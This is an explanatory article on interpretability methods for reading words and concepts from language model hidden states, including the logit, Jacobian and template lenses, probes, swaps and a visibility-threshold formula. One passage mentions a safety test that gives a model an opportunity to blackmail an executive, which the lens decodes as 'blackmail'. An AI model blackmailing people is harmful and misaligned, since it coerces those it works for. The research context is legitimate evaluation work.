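# Compositional meaning and single-token content in language model representations

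## What does it mean to read a word off a model's hidden state?

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but in between it works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious translation into English. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, have several ways to turn a vector into words. The simplest is to compare the vector with every word the model can output and list the best matches in order. A token readout is any method that ends in such a ranked list.

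Token readouts work well for the identity of a thing. While a model answers a question about France, the word "France" tends to appear near the top of the list. Readouts work less well for compositional meaning, which comes from a combination of words and which no single word carries. For example, neither "hot" nor "dog" means food on its own. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave the small model Phi-2 the prompt "The hot dog was", and Phi-2 continued with "too spicy for the child", treating the hot dog as food. Yet the plain readout of its middle layers listed words like "not", "made" and "more". It listed the same kind of words for "The cold dog was", which Phi-2 continued with "shivering in the snow". Whether anyone can read compositional meaning off a model's hidden state depends a good deal on what "read" means.

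### From tokens to scores

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which nostalgebraist (2020) examined in *interpreting GPT*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words and most phrases take several.

At each token position, the model holds one vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP works on what the position already holds. Because the layers add to a running total, researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream. In the largest GPT-2, it has 1,600 numbers and goes through 48 layers. At the start, it encodes little more than the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which has one row for each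 token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers and the vocabulary only three tokens, and that the hidden state was (2, −1, 0.5).

| Token | Its row in the unembedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1.5, −1, 1) | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
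| the | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| dog | (−0.5, 1, 1) | −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5 |

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of about 95% for "France", 5% for "the" and 0.2% for "dog". The row for "France" is a token direction, a direction in the space of hidden states that belongs to one vocabulary token. The further a hidden state extends along it, the higher the score for "France".

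If the third number of the hidden state rises from 0.5 to 5.5, every score goes up by 5 and the probabilities don't change. If a model stored the fact "this is a food" in that number, no ranking of tokens would show it, although anyone who looked at the number itself would find it. This example leaves out the rescaling that real models apply before the unembedding. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so a direction that raises every score equally is unlikely. But a direction can still favour thousands of unrelated tokens by tiny amounts, and then the top of the list is close to noise.

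### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The model applies the unembedding only after the last layer. In a 2020 post, nostalgebraist applied it to the middle layers too, a method known as the logit lens, and found the results surprisingly legible. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses of the right part of speech. Later layers gave better guesses, which converged on the model's final prediction. As nostalgebraist noted, the lens shows only some of what is going on inside the model, and the hidden states may contain information that scores over tokens cannot express.

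A model could rotate its hidden state at every layer, undo the rotation later and compute exactly the same outputs, but the logit lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates across layers. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

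Neither reason is a guarantee. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, though only the last layers have to satisfy that. Some models break the assumption badly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

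The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small thought experiment. Take the hidden state h(ℓ, t), which the model holds after layer ℓ at position t, and nudge it. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at position t and, through attention, at every later position t′. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the Jacobian is the matrix of those proportions. The lens uses its average:

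J(ℓ) = average, over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts, of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read a hidden state h from layer ℓ, multiply it by this matrix and then proceed as the model does at its last layer:

readout(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

Here W is the unembedding and norm is the model's own rescaling. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Apart from the rescaling, a token's direction under the Jacobian lens is its row of W · J(ℓ), so it differs from layer to layer.

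The method depends mostly on averaging. A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a hidden state's general tendency to make a certain word more likely and the effects of that particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over source positions, later positions and a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text, which brings the result closer to the general tendency. Including later positions matters because a model may represent a concept at one position and express it only several tokens later, or never.

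Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, showed that the average Jacobian approximates the slope of a least-squares linear fit to f(h), the average final hidden state from this position onward given the current hidden state h. That slope is Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹. Integration by parts shows that the two are exactly equal if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. Real hidden states are not quite Gaussian, and the layers in between are not linear. Both errors shrink as the layer approaches the output, which is one explanation for why the lens fails in early layers. A small share of position pairs carries most of the sensitivity, and the lens improved when Yan and colleagues built it from only the top 10 to 20% of positions.

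The Hugging Face explainer *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer model. The prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", never mentions a spider. Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top token from layer 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. The Jacobian lens therefore showed the intermediate step several layers earlier, though its output is still a list of tokens.

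### Probes, contrasts, patches and swaps

Four other techniques recur in this literature, and each answers a slightly different question.

A linear probe can test for a property that has no token of its own. The researcher collects hidden states with known labels, such as "food" and "animal", and fits a classifier of the form w · h + b, so the direction w comes from the labels rather than the vocabulary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the many kinds of information that such probes have found, but they warn against concluding too much from its presence, since the model may never use it. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probe accuracy is also neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a representation is linear.

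A contrastive readout compares two closely matched prompts. Tuomi subtracts the second prompt's hidden state from the first's at the same layer and position, then multiplies the difference by the unembedding to score each token. Whatever the two prompts share cancels, so the highest-scoring tokens reflect what the first prompt has and the second lacks, and the lowest-scoring tokens reflect the reverse. For "hot dog" minus "cold dog", the function words disappeared and "delicious" and "flavor" appeared. A different comparison prompt would give different words.

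Activation patching tests which of a model's internal values cause its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of these values during one run with values saved from a run on another input, then observing the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one hidden state from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Patching a whole hidden state shows where the information is, but not which part of the vector holds it.

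Gurnee and colleagues use a more precise intervention, a swap. They measure how much of each of two token directions is in a hidden state, exchange the two amounts, and leave the part of the state perpendicular to both directions unchanged. On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

### Four ways to be unreadable

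A lens always returns a list of words, even when it fails and the words are irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues found positions whose top tokens made no sense to them, and they could not tell whether the cause was noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that they did not recognise. Behaviour partly settles the question, because a model's output depends on its hidden states. If Phi-2 continues the two dog prompts differently, something in those states must differ. Tuomi similarly notes that a component that matches no token direction will not appear in the readout, so its absence there is not evidence of its absence from the state. "Not readable from a token direction" can therefore mean four different things even when the model represents the distinction well. Every case that follows falls under one or more of them.

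*The concept has no one-token name.* The unembedding has rows for "black" and "hole" but none for "black hole". Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence that described a black hole without naming it, and the Jacobian lens listed "black" at rank 8. Adding or averaging the two token directions does not solve the problem, because "hole black" would get the same vector. In such a case, the model may well have a single direction for the whole concept even though the vocabulary has no token for it. The solution is to build a vector for the phrase.

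*One direction carries the property, but no token names it.* This is the third number in the toy example. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a real example from Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the model's output expresses it. A probe can learn any direction from the labels, but the model's output can use only the difference between the rows of the two candidate answers. If the information lies along some other direction, a probe can find it but the output doesn't express it.

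Such directions can also affect behaviour. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or plurals, by subtracting the average hidden state without worked examples from the average with them. Adding some of these vectors back into the model produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, yet projecting them through the unembedding gave incoherent tokens. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer; in 3, the lens found the answer but steering failed. A more flexible, nonlinear decoder recovered the answer in 5 of those 10. In the other 5, there may have been no hidden answer to find, because the lens was applied before steering and the vector may have supplied an instruction that the hidden state lacked.

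*The meaning depends on several directions at once, or on a product of vectors.* In the hot-dog case, Tuomi found that moving the cold-dog state along an "edible" direction barely changed the prediction in the middle layers, and neither did making the state less pet-like. Doing both changed the prediction from an animal to food.

Order is harder to read off a hidden state. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the sequence 2, 1, 7. If a model added one vector per number, the sum would be the same for 2, 7, 1. If it first multiplies each number's vector by a vector for its position and then adds the products, the sum preserves the order. A probe can then recover the order because "a 1 in second place" has its own direction, but a list of tokens would show only that the sequence contains a 1, a 2 and a 7.

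*The information is spread over several positions.* All the lenses read one hidden state at a time. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that the average of the hidden states across a generated text captured its meaning better than the state at any single token. They consider this consistent with information being distributed over the text. But averaging also cancels out what is specific to each token, so the single states may still contain the meaning.

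These situations can be hard to tell apart. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), probes recovered the number of items in a prompt almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) while the model itself gave the wrong count. The title attributes this gap to the direction, but the probes read an average over all the positions where the items occur, while the model's answer comes from the last position alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from where the count is stored.

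## Why are named things easy to read, and what changes when a name has several tokens?

Countries, animals and famous people are easy to read with a token readout because they have names, many of the names are a single token, and a model can use the same name in much the same way in thousands of unrelated texts. This consistency suits the Jacobian lens, whose averaging favours general tendencies over the effects of a single prompt. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the average also favours directions whose effect grows on the way to the output or lasts over many later tokens. This preference isn't necessarily strong, and it weakens near the output, where the Jacobian approaches the identity matrix.

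Averaging a model's representations of "France" across a travel guide, a war history and a quiz question will keep a direction that all three share, but will tend to remove one that appears in only one kind of sentence.

### Swapping one name for another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues extended the swap of "spider" for "ant" from a single prompt to 50 questions, each with an unspoken middle step. For each question, they picked a random alternative from the same category as the middle step, such as another animal, and swapped the two token directions at every position. They counted a trial as a success only if the answer that fits the alternative became the model's top choice, which happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

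These swaps might instead have worked because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8". Swapping the animals would then change the number without the model using the animal. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the middle step took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which overlap alone does not predict. In a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

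A direction that carries a thing's identity should also work for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, and replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way each time. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. They then ran 192 such swaps over 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, and the expected answer ranked first in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101.

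Success varied widely by category, which the totals don't show. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words worked in none of 48. Swaps between months sometimes worked, and swaps between animals rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the expected answer often appeared lower in its ranked list.

The arithmetic of a swap explains part of this. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount a of the direction for "France", v(F), and an amount b of the direction for "China", v(C). Exchanging the amounts changes the state by

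(a − b) · (v(C) − v(F))

If the state contains little of "France", a − b is close to zero and the swap has little effect. Before intervening, Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each hidden state aligned with the token direction of its own concept. Alignment was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and it predicted which swaps would succeed.

It is less clear why number words align so weakly. The model may do its arithmetic on small numbers somewhere other than the token directions, or its direction for "seven" may differ from the one the lens assigns to the token. A related experiment shows that the first explanation is possible. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a text with lines of even width. When the model continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right column. No number tokens appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in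 the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked for the width of a line, number tokens appeared at twenty positions, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The model evidently had the count in both cases. But a running count isn't the same as a number word in the prompt, so a mismatch of directions could still explain the failed swaps.

### How little of the vector the readout uses

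Swaps succeed even though token directions seem to capture only a small part of what a model represents about a concept such as France. Gurnee and colleagues measured this part by building a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector by a mixture of 16 token directions. In the median case, this token-aligned part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length).

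That small part still largely determined the model's answer when it had to name something. The researchers told the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. They swapped the sport for another in three ways and counted how often the new sport reached the model's top five outputs.

| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The pure token directions | 88% |
| The token-aligned part of the concept vectors | 59% |
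| The remaining part, with about 93% of the variance | 5% |

Even the last 5% seems to have passed through the token directions, because it fell to zero when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant token amounts at their original values in all layers.

However, they rescaled all the swaps to the same size, so the table compares the effects of the two parts at equal length rather than at their natural sizes. A part with 6.5% of a vector's squared length naturally has about a quarter of the vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), while the remainder has about 97%.

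The result was less extreme for questions with an unstated middle step, where 25 token directions covered 10–15% of the variance of a separately built vector for that step. Swapping only the part of the vector covered by those directions changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the pure token directions changed it on 60%. Swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer on 28% of prompts, and holding the token amounts fixed reduced this to 6%.

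Some of the remaining variance probably supports processing that never requires a name. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and swapped the token direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The direction that a readout lists as "Spanish" carried the name of the language, which the model needs to answer questions about it, but something else kept the model writing in Spanish.

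### Real and invented names

A famous name brings associations beyond the word itself. Tuomi compared prompts about real people with matching prompts about invented ones, such as "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the". Phi-2 continued both kinds with something specific, but the contrastive readout at layer 28 gave very different words for the real and invented sides.

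| Name | Phi-2's continuation | Top tokens for that side |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Tesla | Tesla coil | Tesla, alternating, Altern, electric |
| Ludvig von Vogelkirche | first practical electric motor | Vog, v, von, Von |
| Marie Curie | the elements polonium and radium | radio, Radio, Radiation, radioactive |
| Helena Brandström | a new species of moth | Brand, M, H, a |

The readout returned facts for the real names but only pieces of the names themselves for the invented ones. Length could confound this comparison, because the Vogelkirche name has seven more tokens than Tesla's, so the readout compares different positions in the text. Tuomi repeated the test with an invented "Halvard Kessler", whose name and frame had the same number of tokens as those of Tesla, Curie and Newton. The readout still returned "gravity" for Newton and "alternating" for Tesla, but it returned "Kessler" and unrelated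 fragments for Kessler.

The readout also separated cases that the model's confidence did not. Phi-2 gave a height of 3,724 metres for the real Mount Cook and about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. The entropy of its next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, was similar for the two (2.14 and 2.36), suggesting that it was almost equally sure of both. But Cook's side of the contrast showed "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks", while Silverhorn's showed "1100", "1200" and "1300".

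These are a few hand-picked cases in one small model, and a missing token doesn't prove that the signal is zero. Still, the matched lengths make it unlikely that "Vog" and "von" appeared just because the name was long. Phi-2 had apparently learned nothing to associate with that name. Well-known words can also read as fragments, but for a different reason.

### When a familiar word comes in pieces

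"Photosynthesis" has no token of its own in Claude's vocabulary. On a question whose unstated middle step was photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens's closest result was "phot", according to Gurnee and colleagues. In a safety test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens listed "black" and "ext". A reader who knows the scenario will recognise the start of "blackmail" and perhaps of "extortion", but without that context "black" could just as well be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee".

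The lens returns a fragment because a model can only write the word in pieces. Its probability is a product:

P(photosynthesis) = P(phot) × P(the remaining pieces, given phot)

A hidden state that makes the model more likely to say "photosynthesis" directly raises the first factor. The model computes the second factor only at a later position, after it has written "phot". Getting the slope for the whole word would require generating the first pieces and then working backwards, and the slope would no longer come from a single set of averages.

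Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of name length with 126 questions whose middle step had between one and four tokens, counting how often that step appeared among the Jacobian lens's top ten entries. The lens did well on one-token words and got sharply worse as the number of tokens grew. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. Swaps showed the same trend over 112 pairs, 53 with one-token words and 59 with longer ones. All these questions require the model to work out a familiar concept on the way to an answer. Only the number of tokens in the concept's name changes, so the decline comes largely from how the vocabulary splits words.

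### Does the model have the whole word?

A readout of "phot" would be accurate if the model itself had only the pieces. Several lines of research suggest that it has more.

The tokens that make up a word or name are often meaningless on their own. Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to direction. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the hidden state at the last token of such a word, or of a name like "Neil Young", quickly loses information about its component tokens, within the early layers. They interpret this loss as a sign that the model has replaced the tokens with an item from an internal vocabulary. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes that vocabulary as a soft inner lexicon. The model combines several vectors to form a word instead of looking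 it up in a fixed table, and it may retrieve the same word at more than one layer.

To study how a model combines the pieces of a word, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took English words that have their own token in Llama-2-7B and split each into two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They then compared the hidden state at the second piece with the state for the intact word near the end of the network. For the fifth of words whose two states were most similar, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth. The result depends heavily on where the word is split. The model recovers "advanced" from "ad" plus "vanced", but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

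To find out which components join the pieces, they compared successful splits with failed ones. "Po" and "or" combine well into "poor", while "err" and "or" combine badly into "error". The second piece is the same in both, so any difference must come from the first. Copying the output of attention at layer 1 (counting from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the state towards "poor", closing 53% of the gap. A comparable patch in ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only about 6%. The result was reversed for pairs that share their first piece, like "folder" and "food", where patching attention closed 1% of the gap and patching the MLP closed 53%.

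Attention carries a signal about the earlier piece to the later one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The signal is faint. The three most important attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) write vectors whose average cosine similarity to the intact word's embedding (the vector a token starts with) is only 0.053. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, though in some the process took up to ten layers. A linear probe on early hidden states predicted whether the fusion would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in natural text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their method needs a one-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't directly test words that never have one.

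Later layers use these whole words. Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy text from earlier in the prompt. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy. Concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word, so for "windowpane", which Llama-2-7B splits into "window", "p" and "ane", they attend to "ane". When the researchers disabled the 32 strongest token induction heads and gave the model a sentence to repeat, it paraphrased instead. Disabling concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying.

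They also copied the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translates Spanish into Italian to one that translates Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word, so what these heads carry can't be the spelling of the Spanish word or of its Italian translation.

In the follow-up paper *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau used the weights of the two kinds of heads to build two matrices, one for extracting a word's meaning from a hidden state and one for extracting its written form. They tested them on analogies such as "Athens minus Greece plus Poland". Raw hidden states from Llama-2-7B gave the right capital about half the time at best. With the meaning matrix applied, accuracy was comparable to the model's when prompted to answer such analogies. For analogies about written form, such as "code"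 to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", the written-form matrix raised accuracy from around 30% to around 80%. The state at the end of a word therefore contains both its meaning and its spelling. A suitable matrix can separate them, whereas the unembedding was made to score the next piece of text.

### The template lens

If the model has a state for the whole word, it should be possible to find that state's direction without going through the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues present the template lens as a first attempt at this. It works in four steps.

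1. Start with a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style, and none of them contains w.
2. Run the model on these passages and average the hidden states at the final position. This gives a mean vector μ(w) for each layer.
3. Subtract μ, the mean over all words. What remains is specific to being about to say w.
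4. Whiten the result, which means multiplying it by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

The template for w is then

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ(w) − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. To read a hidden state, one projects it onto every template from the same layer and ranks the words. Swaps work as they do with token directions.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose hidden states had two independent numbers, with variances of 100 and 1, and that the states before "photosynthesis" differed from the average by (5, 2). The gap of 2 is strong evidence because the second number typically strays from its average by only 1, while the gap of 5 is weak evidence because the first typically strays by 10. Dividing each gap by its variance gives (0.05, 2), which puts nearly all the weight on the second number. When the numbers are correlated, the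 inverse covariance also corrects for the correlations.

Whitening also links the template lens to the Jacobian lens, through a result called Stein's lemma. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a smooth function, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ · E[g(x) · (x − μ)]

Let x be the hidden state and g(x) the probability that the next word is w. The left side is the average slope of that probability, which is nearly what the Jacobian lens computes for a one-token word. The right side weights each hidden state by its probability of leading to w, so the expectation equals P(w) · (μ(w) − μ), where P(w) is how often w occurs. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the template scaled by P(w), which changes its length but not its direction. Yan and colleagues used the same identity to derive the link between the Jacobian lens and linear regression.

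The argument is only a motivation, because hidden states aren't Gaussian and the probability of the next word depends on earlier positions as well as on x. But the templates do work on longer words. On the photosynthesis question, the template lens put the whole word near the top of its list, and on the blackmail transcript it returned "blackmail". For a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the Jacobian lens directions for the first tokens of the two names did not change the answer.

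Across the 126 questions and 112 swap pairs, the template lens did about equally well whether the word had one token or four. On one-token words, it was slightly worse than the Jacobian lens for reading and modestly better for swapping, but that order was reversed on the original 50 questions. The samples are too small to settle differences like these. With 59 longer swap pairs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But the samples are large enough to show that the Jacobian lens does worse on long words and the template lens doesn't.

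Like the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's output from its middle layers, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early and skips the intermediate steps. This is probably because templates pick up anything that tends to accompany a word, whereas the Jacobian lens measures the effect of a small change. In the last layer, the template lens's top ten entries included the next word only 67% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues also removed a few words that kept appearing in transcripts where they had no obvious relevance. Making a template for each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, so a list of 12,700 words needs almost four million runs at 300 per word. Words that aren't on the list can never appear. Another method, the oracle lens, generates phrases freely but takes even more compute.

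### Does the Jacobian lens work outside Claude?

One attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. It tested how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, with a rank of 220 versus 221. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it within about the top 40. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

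Predicting the next token is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, however. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that it was the worst of three lenses at this on Sonnet 4.5, which they consider a strength. The tuned lens predicted best, but it tended to jump to the answer and miss the steps that led there. Their own comparison used questions whose middle step appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of these questions, narrowly on two and by a wide margin on four. The GPT-2 test included nothing comparable. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less for the Jacobian lens to correct. The Jacobian lens doesn't seem to need a very large model, since it showed "spider" several layers earlier than the logit lens did on Gemma-3-4b, which is much smaller than most current models.

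A second result from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. The replication also scored tokens one to five places ahead, where a lens that averages over later positions should have an advantage. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at every distance, and on GPT-2 medium the gap was wider at five tokens ahead than at one. This may be partly because a high Jacobian lens score means a word is likely to come up at some point, not at an exact place. But that doesn't explain why the logit lens, which only targets the current position, did better.

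The recipe may also need adjusting for small models. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical early-layer rank on GPT-2 small from about 8,300 to about 400, although the lens still lost at every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few positions brought no meaningful improvement. The replication also showed that rank scores can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the lens's entries made it win on rank at 7 of 11 layers, but the trimmed lens produced only nine different top tokens over all 60 prompts, all of them commas and other filler. Such tokens are common, so guessing them every time gives a decent rank.

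Another criticism is that a high score is ambiguous even when the lens works. Yan and colleagues found that most of the lens's sensitivity comes from a few position pairs, which either lie close together or involve one of a few special positions. A token can therefore rank highly because the model is about to output it or because the model is keeping it available for later, and the ordinary lens doesn't distinguish the two. Yan and colleagues try to separate them by masking parts of the Jacobian before averaging.

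The choice of vocabulary is a more basic limitation, and Gurnee and colleagues largely agree with their critics on this point. They suspect that some of their swaps failed because the concepts have no single-token name. For example, a model that writes numbers digit by digit may still have a direction for "twenty-two".

### Long names and combined meanings

The number of tokens in a concept's name doesn't alone determine whether the concept is compositional or readable. "Photosynthesis" has several tokens, but the model can treat it as one unit, and a single template recovers it. Number words can be single tokens with simple meanings, but their swaps failed in every trial.

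"Cats chase dogs" poses a different problem. Each word is short and common, so a lens could list all three, but the list would not show which animal does the chasing. A larger vocabulary would not help much, because 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs can form a billion sentences of this kind, and each would need its own template. The template lens can handle words with several tokens because the number of common words is limited, whereas the number of ways to combine them is practically unlimited.

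"Hot dog" falls between these cases. It is a fixed expression, so it could have a template like any long word. But "hot" and "dog", unlike "phot", are complete words with their own meanings, and the model has to set at least one of those meanings aside.

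## How strong must a signal be before a token readout shows it?

A token readout ranks tens of thousands of tokens, and any vector, even a random one, aligns slightly with some of them. A concept reaches the top of the list only if its signal is stronger than the best of these chance matches. The strength it needs depends mostly on the model's width, the number of values in each hidden state. Tuomi uses a formula for this minimum strength, which helps predict what kinds of meaning a readout will miss.

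The formula measures strength as an energy fraction, the share of a vector's squared length that lies along one token direction. For a vector x and a token direction u,

f = cos²(x, u)

For example, the vector (3, 4) has a squared length of 25, of which 9 lies along the first axis, so a token pointing along that axis has an energy fraction of 36%. Fractions along perpendicular directions add up to at most 100%, so a larger fraction for one token leaves a smaller possible total for tokens in directions perpendicular to it.

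### The best accidental match

Suppose that x points in a random direction, unrelated to any token. Its energy fractions along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each is 1/d on average. For Phi-2, whose width is 2,560, that is 0.039%. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) reports that most angles between random vectors in high dimensions are close to 90 degrees. In Phi-2's space, they typically differ from 90 degrees by about one degree.

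But a readout shows the best matches out of V tokens, not a typical one. In high dimensions, the cosine with any one token roughly follows a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The chance that it exceeds c in either direction is at most 2 · exp(−d·c²/2), so the expected number of tokens that exceed c is at most

2V · exp(−d·c²/2)

Setting this to 1 and solving for c² gives an estimate of the best accidental match:

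c² = 2 ln(2V) / d

The logarithm includes a factor of 2 because a contrastive readout lists the lowest scores as well as the highest. Phi-2 has a vocabulary of V ≈ 51,200 tokens, so 2 ln(2V) is about 23.1. The best accidental match therefore has about 23 times the energy of an average one.

Now suppose that a share f of the vector's energy lies along one token and that the remainder, 1 − f, is random. The best accidental match of the remainder is about (1 − f) · 2 ln(2V) / d. The token stands out if f is larger than this. Setting the two equal and solving for f gives the visibility threshold:

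f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

For Phi-2, this is 23.1 / 2,583.1, or 0.89%.

| Model | Width d | Vocabulary V | Average match (1/d) | Threshold f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.130% | 2.91% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 50,257 | 0.063% | 1.42% |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 51,200 | 0.039% | 0.89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 151,936 | 0.024% | 0.61% |

Vocabulary size has little effect on the threshold because it appears only inside a logarithm. Giving Phi-2 the vocabulary of Qwen3-8B, which is almost three times as large, would raise its threshold only from 0.89% to 0.98%.

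These percentages look small because they are fractions of squared length. A token with an energy fraction of 0.89% has a cosine of 0.094 with the vector, so a component with more than 9% of the vector's length can still be indistinguishable from accidental matches.

### Is the remainder really random?

The derivation assumes that the remainder is isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction) and that each token is a separate chance for an accidental match. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured the best token match for random directions in a model with the same width as GPT-2 small. The average cosine was 0.143, or 2.0% of the energy, whereas the formula predicts about 0.17, or 2.9%.

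Part of the gap comes from the formula, which uses an upper bound on the probability. A more exact calculation for independent tokens gives a cosine of 0.15 to 0.16. The rest probably comes from overlap between token directions. Oskin found that a single direction accounts for most of the variance of the unembedding, so there are fewer independent chances for a match. The threshold is therefore somewhat too strict for a random remainder.

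The threshold f* can be too low for a real hidden state. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found a shared bias in the scores that correlated with token frequency (r = 0.656). Subtracting this bias changed the logit lens's rank for the target token at layer 0 from 43 to 910. Common words therefore have a systematic advantage in a plain readout, and a concept whose strength exceeds f* can still rank below them.

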